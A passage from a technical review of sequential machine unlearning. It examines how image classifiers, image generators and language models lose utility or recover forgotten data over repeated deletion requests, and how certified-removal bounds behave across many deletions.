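An experiment by George and colleagues helps to separate drift from this overlap. They tested versions of their unlearning method with different safeguards, each on a sequence of ten removals. A version that penalised the distance the weights moved at each request scored 78% on unrelated concepts but only 39% on related ones. A version that instead kept training the model to reproduce its earlier behaviour on other concepts, mainly those nearest to the removed one, scored 85% and 61%. Using both safeguards gave 87% and 74%.

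Limiting drift therefore seems to protect unrelated abilities fairly well and related ones poorly. The test is imperfect because the penalty applied to the distance from the previous model rather than the original, so ten short moves can still add up to a long one. George and colleagues also don't report how far the weights moved in each version, and training on earlier behaviour may itself have reduced drift.

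The size of each change also matters. Many methods redirect every prompt for an unwanted concept to one fixed substitute. In a version of George and colleagues' method that did this, accuracy on unrelated concepts was 88% after one removal and 55% after ten. When they instead chose for each prompt the replacement that the model already treated most similarly, accuracy was 89% after one removal and 87% after ten. A test with a single request would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

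Some drift also appears unnecessary for forgetting. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) reports that, in language models, a recovery stage after unlearning could generally reverse part of the internal change while leaving forgetting quality largely intact. Parameter drift is therefore a useful warning sign, but the harm depends on where the weights have moved and what else relies on them.

### When requests push the same way

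Shi and colleagues have a similar concern about overlap, but they study what happens to forgetting. They start with gradient difference, taking one step per request and adding a weight λ for the retain set.

For a neural network this is hard to analyse over many requests. The team therefore first considers a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, and measures its error by squared loss. The gradient is then itself a linear function of the weights, and each request changes them according to the rule

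w_t = A_t w_{t−1} − c_t, with A_t = I + M_F − λM_R.

Here w_t is the weights after request t, and I is the identity matrix. M_F is the step size times a matrix that measures how strongly the predictions on the forget set respond to changes in the weights in each direction. M_R is the same for the retain set, and c_t depends on the correct answers in both sets. Each request starts from the previous result, so after three requests the original weights have been multiplied by A₁, then A₂, then A₃.

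The main theorem has two conditions. There must be a set of directions W that every request shares, in the sense that A_t never turns a movement within W into one outside it. And along every direction in W, the forget set must outweigh the retain set by at least some fixed amount ρ greater than zero:

vᵀ(M_F − λM_R)v ≥ ρ‖v‖² for every v in W.

Under these conditions, t requests stretch any component of the weights in W by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)^t.

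For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x, and every record has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The weight starts at 1.1, so the model's predictions are off by 0.1. There is no retain set for now, and the step size is 0.05. Unlearning a record moves the weight away from the correct answer by 5% of the current error, so ρ = 0.05. The error grows from 0.1 to 0.105 after one request, to 0.27 after 20 and to 13.2 after 100.

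Adding retained records with the same x and the same correct answer can slow, stop or reverse this growth. With λ = 0.5, the growth rate halves to 2.5% and the error after 100 requests is about 1.2. With λ = 1, the forget and retain gradients cancel and the weight does not move. With λ = 2, the error shrinks at every request, and the model fits the deleted records better than before. The error therefore grows only if the forget gradient is larger than the retain gradient along the shared direction. Otherwise, the model forgets nothing along that direction.

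### Two ways to fail while the model keeps working

Exponential growth cannot go on for long in a model that still works. Suppose the one-weight model is useful only while its weight stays below 1.3. After 22 requests the weight is at 1.29, and another full step would take it over the limit. Shi and colleagues argue that there are two ways to stay within bounds:

- The program can make smaller moves along the shared direction. New requests then change the model too little, and it forgets their data less well. Shi and colleagues call this forward failure.
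- The program can move back along the shared direction. This cancels part of what earlier requests did, so the model's behaviour on data it had forgotten starts to recover. They call this backward failure.

They call either outcome plasticity collapse. Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep changing in response to training, and other researchers had already found that it can decline when a network learns many tasks in a row. The term applies only if the model's utility stays roughly stable. If the weights do go out of bounds, utility falls, as Lee and colleagues observed in image generators.

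George and colleagues' results show both sides of this trade-off. They also tested two methods, DUGE and SMem, that retain unrelated concepts better over a sequence of removals. After ten removals, these methods still scored 73% and 67% on unrelated concepts, about twice Concept Ablation's score. But their unlearning accuracy fell from 96% after the first removal to 74% and 73%.

### Tests on image classifiers

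Shi and colleagues tested their account on two collections of small photographs, Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100. In one set of experiments, each request deleted a random 1% of the training images. In the other, each request deleted a whole class, meaning every image with a particular label. They compared five methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on the retain set.
- NegGrad+ adds gradient ascent on the forget set, much like gradient difference.
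- Random labelling trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen labels.
- SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images.
- MUNBa treats forgetting and retaining as two parties in a negotiation and calculates a compromise between their gradients.

After each request, the team measured accuracy on the images just deleted and treated lower accuracy as better forgetting. For comparison, they also removed each set independently from the original model.

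With random deletions on Tiny-ImageNet, all five methods became worse at forgetting as deletions accumulated. On average, accuracy on the last forget set was about 33% higher than when the same method removed that set alone, though the paper does not specify whether the 33% is in percentage points or a relative increase. NegGrad+ deteriorated the most. Accuracy on the retain set and on test images mostly stayed stable, so checking overall performance would not have revealed the problem.

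Whole classes were easier to forget at first. When only one class was removed, the model's accuracy on it typically fell to near zero. When classes were removed in sequence, fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and MUNBa again did worse on later requests. Random labelling and SalUn did better on new requests, but the model became able to recognise classes they had removed earlier. In one run with SalUn, most of the classes removed in requests 35 to 60 were well forgotten at the time but recognisable again later.

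The results on CIFAR-100 were less uniform:

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, random 1% | Tiny-ImageNet, whole classes | CIFAR-100, random 1% | CIFAR-100, whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Later requests fail | Later requests fail | Utility falls | Forgets too little even once |
| NegGrad+ | Later requests fail | Later requests fail | Utility falls | Later requests fail |
| Random labelling | Later requests fail | Earlier classes return | Later requests fail | Earlier classes return |
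| SalUn | Later requests fail | Earlier classes return | Later requests fail | Earlier classes return |
| MUNBa | Later requests fail | Both | Forgets too little even once | Forgets too little even once |

Plasticity collapse appeared in only five of the ten combinations on CIFAR-100, although Shi and colleagues describe it as universal. In two others the model lost so much utility that the definition no longer applied, and in three the method had hardly worked even on a single request. Still, no method in any of the four experiments forgot well at the start, preserved utility and kept forgetting well to the end.

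*CATA* (2026) also reports that accuracy on several removed classes fell sharply after each removal but had partly recovered by the end of the sequence. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes the same effect for individual samples.

For an operator, this may be worse than new deletions becoming less effective, because it affects requests that already seemed complete. Ana's deletion might pass every check in January, and her data might still become recognisable again after Chloe's request in June. To notice, the operator would have to repeat all earlier checks after each new request, which would mean keeping some of the deleted data.

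### How much the theory explains

The experiments show that forgetting deteriorates over a sequence. They are weaker evidence for Shi and colleagues' explanation of why.

The theorem is about the product of the matrices A_t, and growth in that product does not guarantee growth in the weights, because the terms c_t can cancel it. For example, if the one-weight model starts at exactly w = 1, the first step gives 1.05 × 1 − 0.05 = 1, and the weight never changes. The link from growth to the two failures is an argument about what must happen if the weights stay bounded. Shi and colleagues do not prove that a training program will fail in either way.

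The extension of the theorem to neural networks assumes that a network's output changes linearly with its weights. This is reasonable for small changes in the weights, but the theorem describes changes that grow exponentially, and a large enough change would violate the assumption.

The condition that the forget set outweighs the retain set is also hard to meet. Shi and colleagues expect it to hold for moderate λ when both sets come from the same source. But a random 1% of the images should resemble the rest, so M_F and M_R should be similar on average and nearly cancel at λ = 1.

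Three of the five methods don't fit the growth formula. Fine-tuning has no ascent step, so in the linear model M_F disappears and A_t shrinks the weights' distance from a good fit to the retained data. Random labelling and SalUn use ordinary descent towards wrong labels, which also shrinks distances. Shi and colleagues include these methods because, they argue, all of them move the weights at least partly in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. A single update may do this, but that does not give the exponential growth the theorem requires. All three methods still failed, so something else must be contributing.

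The team also looked for signs of the mechanism in the weights. Each request tended to change them less than the one before, most noticeably where forgetting deteriorated most. The team then measured how much of each update lay along the main direction common to all the updates, and this share fell towards zero as later requests began to fail. Where forgotten classes returned, updates along the main direction repeatedly switched sign, as they would if new requests were undoing old ones.

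The switching signs fit the theory well. The falling share is less convincing, because the early updates were the largest and so had the most influence on the calculated direction. Later updates could therefore appear to turn away from a shared direction even if each request had its own direction.

The step counts from Lee and colleagues provide a small check using an image generator. They trained until each concept was gone, and the six sequential requests took 400, 300, 500, 100, 600 and 200 steps. Later concepts were no harder to remove than earlier ones. Six requests may be too few for resistance to build up, and a damaged image generator may reach the 99% target more easily. The stopping rule could also explain part of the contrast between the two studies. A program that must train until each deletion succeeds will drift more with each one, whereas a program with a fixed amount of training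 may stop before the deletion is complete.

### Larger requests do not solve the problem

The whole-class experiments matter for the idea that operators should remove larger units than individual samples, and they are also the clearer test of forgetting. Like the age-guessing model described earlier, a classifier retrained without a random 1% of its images would still get many of them right, so some of the rise in accuracy that Shi and colleagues count as failure could bring the model closer to a retrained one. But a classifier retrained without any image of a class cannot learn its label, so if the class becomes recognisable again without new training on it, the information must have remained in the weights.

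Removing whole classes one after another failed on both image collections. The image generators also collapsed, even though each request removed an entire style or object. Larger requests could help by reducing the number needed for a given amount of data. But Shi and colleagues compared each class in the sequence with the same class removed alone, and never removed all the classes in one run. Their experiments therefore can't show how much of the failure an operator would avoid by handling the requests together.

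## How much do language models lose over a series of requests?

Language models also deteriorate as they unlearn one thing after another, but the losses vary widely. In experiments with four to 300 requests, some models were useless after a few dozen deletions, while others kept most of their abilities to the end.

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, was an early test of repeated unlearning. One of its six criteria is whether a method can handle successive requests, and the news collection includes four forget sets for a model to unlearn in turn. Shi's team found that the methods of the time did not meet this criterion.

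### Four requests to delete news articles

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) ran the four requests on Llama-2-7B. Their base method was SimNPO, a simpler version of negative preference optimisation (NPO) that doesn't compare the model with a reference copy. They also tried adding a contrastive term to SimNPO, which pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set.

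Retention was measured after each request by asking the model about articles it should still know and scoring how much its wording overlapped with the correct answers. The forgetting score was how far the model's behaviour on the forget set had moved from its original behaviour towards that of a retrained model, with 1 meaning all the way.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
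| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, with contrastive term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, with contrastive term | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

With SimNPO alone, retained knowledge fell by 37% between the first request and the fourth. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.555 for the benchmark's original model, so the first request probably did some damage too.

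The contrastive term held retained knowledge near 0.41, but forgetting weakened with every request. Tang and Khanna combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which ended nearly equal with the term (0.489) and without it (0.460), so the term mostly shifted the damage from retained knowledge to forgetting.

At 30% of its normal strength, the contrastive term did much more harm than either a strong term or none. Retained knowledge dropped from 0.415 after the second request to 0.103 after the third and 0.061 after the fourth. This result is odd, and it suggests that small differences between runs can determine whether a model keeps the knowledge it should retain.

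Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, tested gradient ascent and NPO separately on the same model over four MUSE news requests, combining each method with ordinary training on a retain set. With both methods, utility reached zero during the third or fourth request. They attribute this partly to the task, because erasing the exact text of an article directly disrupts a model's ability to write.

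### Three hundred single records

Each of those requests covered a whole set of articles. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested requests that each covered a single record. They had GPT-4o write 600 records, which included invented personal profiles, imitation research papers and code, and harmful text such as rumours. They trained several models on all 600 records and then deleted 300 of the records one at a time.

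With gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both deleted and retained records fell sharply within the first 25 requests in a series of 100. Unlearning in a single run had little effect by comparison. But 100 separate runs can involve many more weight updates than one, so the difference may be partly due to the number of updates rather than the sequence itself.

Gradient ascent without a retain term is a weak baseline, so Xu and colleagues also tested stronger methods. In the table below, a utility of 1 means the model does as well on the retained records as one trained only on those records. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers, after 300 requests, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

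| Llama-3-8B | Utility after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on retained records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |

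The losses build up unevenly. NPO with the penalty lost about a third of its utility in the first 60 requests and only 0.08 more in the next 240. Gradient difference wiped out nearly all knowledge of the retained records and then restored about half of it, presumably because it kept training on those records.

The results for NPO alone depend heavily on the test. The model lost almost all it knew about the retained records, yet it still solved most of the mathematics problems it could solve before. It had learned the records in a short round of extra training, and such knowledge may be much easier to remove than abilities from its original training. Utility measured on invented records could therefore exaggerate the harm to a deployed model. However, the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored zero on GSM8K, a mathematics test, after 300 NPO requests.

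Larger or different models also kept their utility longer. Under gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B had a utility of 0.68 after 60 requests, though it fell to zero by the 180th. With NPO and the penalty, the chat version of Llama-2-7B kept a utility between 0.82 and 0.89 throughout.

### Sets of invented authors

Most other experiments delete authors from TOFU, the collection of 200 invented writers. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) removed ten authors in five requests, each with two authors and 40 question-and-answer pairs. The original Llama-3.2-3B model had a utility of 0.667.

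| | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.380 | 0.224 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.456 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.554 |
| Training the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.634 | 0.026 | 0.056 |

SimNPO ranked last after one request but was well ahead after five, so a test that stopped after one request would have been misleading. Training the model to refuse seemed harmless at first but had destroyed nearly all of its utility by the third request. Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the differences described here are large.

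Wuerkaixi and colleagues deleted four authors per request from the small model Phi-1.5. With NPO and a retain term, utility fell from 0.524 to 0.184 over five requests. The successive losses were 0.041, 0.035, 0.066, 0.073 and 0.125. The last loss was about three times the first, even though the team halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after every request, leaving it at a sixteenth of its starting value by the fifth.

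Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trained the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, is an exception to this pattern. The model lost 0.083 on the third request but only 0.005 on the fifth.

The team's own method, ALKN, is designed for sequences of requests and limits which weights each request changes. It kept 87% of the original utility in this experiment, but when Belieni and colleagues ran it on a 1B-parameter Llama model, utility fell from 0.599 to 0.004 over five requests. Results from one model and set of training settings evidently don't carry over to another.

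Zare Zade and colleagues made the largest deletions, removing 20 authors per request until 90% were gone after nine requests. They also ran ten requests of two authors each and ten requests of ten authors each. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately in all three experiments, even with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO and refusal training started reasonably well but declined steeply when each request covered ten or 20 authors. In the 20-author experiment, the team's own method held a score of about 75 out of 100 through all nine requests, and a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about deleted answers scored about 70.

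These scores average utility and forgetting, so a model can score steadily even if it has almost no utility. DPO stayed at around 45 throughout the nine requests, but the DPO model may have been nearly useless from the start. In a separate test that deleted 20 authors in one run, its utility was zero and its forgetting score was 74, for an average of 37. The retain set also shrank from 180 authors to 20, so later runs had less data to protect the model's utility.

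Comparing such figures across papers can't show whether handling requests in sequence is itself harmful, because the models, settings and utility scores all differed. With NPO, Belieni and colleagues' 3B model lost 32% of its utility over five requests, and their 1B model lost 17%. Zare Zade and colleagues deleted the same ten authors in a single run, and their model lost 25%.

### The same deletions at the same level of forgetting

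Wuerkaixi and colleagues directly compared sequential unlearning, which they call continual, with independent unlearning of each request and with simultaneous unlearning, which they call joint.

A run that forgets more thoroughly usually does more damage, so a fair comparison has to hold forgetting constant. The team adjusted the learning rates until the models' answers about deleted authors had similar overlap with the correct answers, measured with ROUGE, which counts shared sequences of words.

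They first compared continual with independent unlearning, using NPO with a retain term on five sets of TOFU authors. A request did more harm as part of the sequence than it did alone, and the gap grew as the sequence went on. Later sets being harder to remove can't explain this gap, but the amount of data removed could, because by the fifth request the continual model has unlearned five sets of authors and the independent model only one.

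The joint comparison does control for the amount of data unlearned, because after any given number of requests both models have unlearned the same data to a similar degree. Utility fell drastically under continual unlearning but only mildly under joint unlearning. This is the most direct evidence from language models for Li and colleagues' claim that processing samples in sequence reduces utility, and it agrees with what Lee and colleagues found in image generators.

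The evidence is limited. The paper graphs the differences but doesn't give their size in the text, and its appendix on joint unlearning doesn't identify the model or the dataset. The independent comparison covers one method and five requests. Each request removed a set of records, so the experiment cannot show how hundreds of single-record requests would affect a model.

Matching models on ROUGE is also imperfect. A wrong answer about an author's birthplace still shares many words with the right one, and researchers treat an overlap of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting on TOFU. Two models can both score near 0.35 even though one assigns the correct answer a far lower probability.

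### When the data is already half forgotten

Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose an explanation for this loss, which they call cascading degradation. Before each request, they measured the probability the model gave to the answers it was about to unlearn. That probability was already well below its original level because earlier requests had partly erased similar material. Unlearning that material at full strength then goes too far and damages other knowledge.

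They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each record a probability of having a given label. In gradient ascent, a record's push on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If earlier requests have lowered p from 0.95 to 0.5, the push is ten times as strong. For two forget sets with matching labels and sufficiently similar records, they show that

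‖Δ_sequence‖ > ‖Δ_alone‖ + T·C·√n.

Δ is the change in the weights while the model unlearns the second set, either after the first set or alone. T is the number of training steps, n is the number of records, and C is a positive constant that depends on the data. The size ‖Δ‖ measures how much this change alters the model's predictions on those records, rather than the plain distance the weights move.

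The proof assumes the same number of steps in both cases. An operator who stopped as soon as the data was gone would need fewer steps for half-forgotten data and might avoid the extra damage. The proof is also about gradient ascent, while the experiment used NPO, whose updates weaken as an answer becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. If the models in the matched comparison had forgotten to the same degree, excessive forgetting could not explain why one lost more utility, but it is quite possible that ROUGE missed the excess, for the reason given above.

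A test with unrelated requests supports the idea that the damage depends on how similar the requests are, not only on how many there are. The test alternated between MUSE news articles and the text of Harry Potter books for seven requests. Utility declined only slightly when a Harry Potter request followed a news request, and less than when one Harry Potter request followed another. The standard methods deteriorated sharply when the third request returned to news articles.

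### Losing common words

Xu and colleagues describe a related problem specific to text. Suppose one request covers "My name is Alice" and the next covers "My name is Bob". The operator wants to remove the two names, but a method that lowers the probability of the whole sentence also lowers the probability of "my", "name" and "is". Each similar request targets a new name but lowers the probability of the same shared words again.

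If each request cut the probability of a shared word by 3%, 100 requests would reduce it to about 5% of its original level. The model would be much less likely to use the word, even in sentences that no one asked it to forget.

Requests with shared wording also push the weights in nearly the same direction, so parameter drift grows faster. Xu and colleagues argue that the loss curves more steeply along that direction, which would make further requests riskier.

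The paper's graph of shared words falling towards zero is an estimate, not a measurement from a model. Its best evidence is an experiment with FIT, its method for long sequences of requests, which skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests unless they appear to contain new information. Without this filter, utility on Llama-3-8B was 0.76 instead of 0.88 after 60 requests, and 0.63 instead of 0.71 after 300. The filter also reduces the amount of text the model has to unlearn, which could explain some of the benefit.

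Repeated wording also can't be the main cause of collapse in that experiment, because utility after 300 requests fell to 0.07 when FIT kept the filter but could no longer choose a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request.

Zare Zade and colleagues' results also fit the shared-word account. Their method trains the model to imitate a version of itself in which attention, the mechanism that links each word to earlier ones, has been blurred. Blurring made factual words much less likely but had a smaller effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The method, which largely spares common words, also held up best over nine large requests. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method differs from its competitors in other ways.

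### Facts from the original training

The author profiles in TOFU and the records in Xu and colleagues' study are invented, and a model learns them in a final round of training. Real deletion requests, however, may concern facts that the model picked up from many documents during its original training.

Belieni and colleagues tested this with RWKU, a benchmark about 200 well-known real people. They deleted what Llama-3.2-3B knew about 20 of them in five requests of four people each. Between the first request and the fifth, utility fell by about 14% with both methods, from 0.706 to 0.603 with NPO and from 0.724 to 0.620 with SimNPO. Over five requests on TOFU, also measured from the first request, utility fell by 31% with NPO and 10% with SimNPO. Deleting real facts therefore did not consistently harm the model more or less than deleting TOFU's fictional ones.

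The utility scores on RWKU are inflated, however, because the retain term trained the model on some of the questions used to measure utility. As a result, the original model's score of 0.497 was lower than either method's score after five requests. Gradient ascent's score was also erratic, at 0.482 after three requests, 0.004 after four and 0.366 after five.

A single request can do much more harm under other conditions. Zare Zade and colleagues chose real people whom their model had memorised especially well and removed them in one run. With NPO, utility on questions about comparable people fell from 61 to 21 out of 100, while MMLU fell from 64 to 53. When a model has memorised information this well, most of the loss could come with the first request.

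## Do formal guarantees survive many deletions?

None of the methods in these language-model experiments had a proven limit on how far the unlearned model could be from a retrained one. Such limits have been proven for models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks don't. For convex models, a guarantee can hold through thousands of deletions, but at the expense of lower accuracy or more computation. Some guarantees also fail when people choose what to delete after seeing the model.

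### Hiding what a deletion leaves behind

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) applied the (ε, δ) comparison with retraining to single deletions. They call a deletion that meets this standard certified removal. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell from the model whether the operator removed the record or never used it. In their main experiments, they set ε to 1 and δ to 0.0001. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either one after examining the model. δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails.

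The removal is a Newton step, like Warnecke and colleagues' second-order update, with the Hessian computed on the remaining records. It gives exactly the retrained weights in least-squares regression, where the loss is quadratic, and weights close to them in logistic regression. The gradient residual, which is the gradient of the loss on the remaining data at the new weights, measures the error. It is zero only if the new weights minimize that loss. For logistic regression on n records, scaled so that none has length greater than 1, the residual after one deletion is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

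Even a tiny residual can reveal that the model trained on a deleted record. Suppose each record has its own weight in a linear model, and that weight is zero unless the model trained on the record. A removal that leaves the weight at 0.001 is very close to retraining, but the nonzero weight proves that the record was there. To hide the residual, the operator adds a random term b·w to the loss during training, where w is the weights and each entry of b comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model with residual u under b is exactly the model that training would have produced under b − u. If u is small compared with σ, an observer who doesn't know b can't tell an imperfect deletion from a different random draw of b.

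### A budget for deletions

The guarantee holds as long as the size of the residual stays below

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

which is about 0.23σ with the settings above. Every deletion uses up part of this budget. After one removal, the weights are the exact minimum of a slightly tilted loss, so the single-removal bound applies again to the next, and the new residual adds to the old one. If each removal leaves a residual of at most r, then T removals leave at most T × r. The program keeps a running total. When the next removal would take the total over the budget, it retrains on the remaining data with a new random term.

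With a million records, λ = 0.01 and σ = 1, each deletion can use up to 0.01 of a budget of 0.228, so the operator must retrain after 22 deletions. Raising σ to 10 allows 228 deletions, but the stronger tilt makes the model less accurate by moving it further from what the data supports. Doubling λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights, cuts the residual to a quarter, but too strong a penalty also reduces accuracy.

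These are worst-case figures. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound that the program can compute from the actual records. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case one, so the budget lasted far longer. It was still well above the true residual, so the program retrains earlier than necessary. Deleting oddly shaped digits used the most budget, because the model depended more on them than on typical ones.

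In a larger test, the team trained linear classifiers to recognise ten types of scene in a million photographs, using features from a network trained on other images. Supporting more than 10,000 removals before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. This drop, which the paper calls small, means nearly 50% more errors from the first day, even if nobody ever requests a deletion. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

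### One batch or a hundred single steps

The same paper has a theorem for removing several records in one Newton step. If the bound for a single record is c, the bound for a batch of m records is about m²c, as long as m is small compared with the dataset. Removing the records one at a time gives a total bound of only about mc.

| How the operator removes 100 records | Bound on the residual | Hessians to invert |
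|---|---|---|
| One batch of 100 | 10,000c | 1 |
| Ten batches of 10 | 1,000c | 10 |
| 100 single removals | 100c | 100 |

A Newton step uses the curvature of the loss at its starting point, and its error grows with the square of the distance it covers. Removing 100 records in one batch may require moving the weights 100 times as far as removing one. An operator who removes records one at a time measures the curvature again after each short move. In that case, if one removal adds an error of c, an operator with a total error limit of 1,000c could remove 1,000 records one at a time but only 31 in one batch.

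Warnecke and colleagues' second-order bound also grows with the square of the number of changed records. Their Appendix F contains the same argument about sequences, that T updates leave a residual of at most T times the bound for one. Splitting a set into T equal parts therefore divides the total bound by T. (The printed proof of the second-order bound appears to lose a factor equal to the size of the dataset, but that factor affects both procedures equally.) Splitting does not help their first-order update, because its bound is proportional to the number of records. The bound is 100 times the single-record bound for either one update of 100 records or 100 updates of one record.

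Splitting one update of each kind into ten steps reduced the residual, sharply on two of the four datasets, but improved accuracy only slightly. The second-order version took ten times as long because it needed a new Hessian at every step.

Inverting a new Hessian for each of m removals takes time of order md³ for a model with d weights. Suriyakumar and Wilson, in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, reduce this to md² by inverting the original model's Hessian once and reusing it. They deleted 5,000 records, about 40% of the data, from a classifier for the same handwritten 3s and 8s. Their method was on average 2,045 times faster than inverting a new Hessian for each request and 2,611 times faster than retraining, with almost no loss of accuracy. These figures imply that inverting a new Hessian for each request was only about 1.3 times faster than retraining. But Guo and colleagues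 measured 0.04 seconds for a removal and 15.6 seconds for retraining on this task, so the comparison depends heavily on the implementation.

With the stored Hessian, however, the error bound grows with m² again, just as in a batch. Removing records one at a time gives a smaller bound only if the operator recomputes the curvature for each removal. The operator doesn't have to act on each request immediately to get this smaller bound, and can wait for 100 requests and then remove the records in 100 small steps. The theorems are an argument against large jumps, so they don't conflict with the experiments in which one simultaneous run did less damage than a sequence. In Lee and colleagues' image generators, for example, each simultaneous run took hundreds of small gradient steps.

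### Keeping the error from growing

In Guo and colleagues' method, the total residual rises until the operator retrains. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) keeps the error bounded however many requests arrive. For each deletion, the method starts from the previous weights, takes a fixed number I of ordinary gradient descent steps on all the remaining data, and adds random noise to the weights before publishing them.

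The proof is simplest for a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Each step then shrinks the distance to the lowest point by at least a fixed proportion. Let q, a number below 1, be the factor by which I steps together shrink it. Deleting one record moves the lowest point by at most some distance s, which is proportional to 1/n. If the weights were a distance e from the old lowest point, after the update they are at most

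q(e + s)

from the new one. Over any number of deletions, this distance never exceeds qs/(1 − q). With q = ½ and a perfectly trained model to start with, the limits after successive deletions are 0.5s, 0.75s, 0.875s and so on, always below s.

The error stays bounded because every run lowers the loss on all the remaining data, which corrects part of the error from earlier runs. Sequential unlearning in Lee and colleagues' image generators lacked this correction because the loss covered only the newest concept.

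Because the error is bounded, so is the noise needed to hide it, and accuracy doesn't decline as deletion requests accumulate. Ignoring constants, the noise raises the loss by about d·e^(−I)/(ε²n²), where I is the number of steps per deletion, so a few extra steps quickly shrink the increase.

The work per deletion is bounded but not small, because each step needs the gradient of every remaining record. If a deletion takes I steps, retraining to the same accuracy takes about I + ln(εn/√d), again ignoring constants. With a million records, 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the logarithm is about 10. If I is 5, retraining takes about 15 steps, so deletion is only about three times faster.

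The guarantee also requires that the dataset never shrink below half its original size, although new records can join and keep the sequence going indefinitely. The operator has to keep the weights without noise as the starting point for the next deletion, and the guarantee doesn't hold against anyone who obtains them. For strongly convex losses, Neel and colleagues have a version that starts from the published, noisy weights instead, but it needs slightly more steps as the sequence gets longer. For losses that are convex but not strongly so, they add a penalty on large weights and prove a weaker accuracy bound, and the method still needs the secret noiseless weights.

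Neural networks can benefit only partly from certified removal. An operator can train most of the network with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit any one record's influence, and use certified removal on a final linear layer. Guo and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, with ε around 0.1 and support for ten removals, and reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

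### How many records can go

Bounding the error relative to retraining does not guarantee a good model, because a model retrained on too little data may itself be poor. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues therefore define deletion capacity as the largest number of records that an operator can unlearn, under a given (ε, δ), while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. The loss must stay within this limit whichever records are deleted.

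Some limit on deletions is unavoidable. Suppose a model estimates a fair coin's average from 1,000 flips, recorded as 500 zeros and 500 ones. If the owners of 100 ones delete their records, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.444. Retraining from scratch on the remaining records gives the same wrong answer. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay accurate, even with access to all the remaining records.

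For convex losses, a Newton step followed by noise can provably delete at least on the order of n/d^(1/4) records from a model with d weights trained on n records. After m deletions, the step lands within a distance proportional to m²/n² of the retrained weights, so noise of about that size is enough. The noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to √d × m²/(n²ε), where a smaller ε means a stricter deletion guarantee. Keeping this increase below 0.01 allows m to be on the order of n√ε/d^(1/4).

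The alternative is to train with enough differential privacy that no group of m records noticeably affects the model. The operator can then leave the model unchanged when deletion requests arrive, but only for up to about n/√d deletions, where n is the number of records and d is the number of weights. With a million records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, this method allows 10,000 deletions, compared with 100,000 for the Newton step.

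*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later established the exact limits for methods based on differential privacy. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that when the forget set resembles the rest of the data, other methods can avoid losing capacity as the number of weights grows.

The original theorem covers a single batch of deletions, and Sekhari and colleagues left open the case where requests arrive over time. Suriyakumar and Wilson use a stored Hessian to handle a stream of requests with the same deletion capacity. In both methods the operator can discard the training data but must keep the Hessian, a table of d² numbers.

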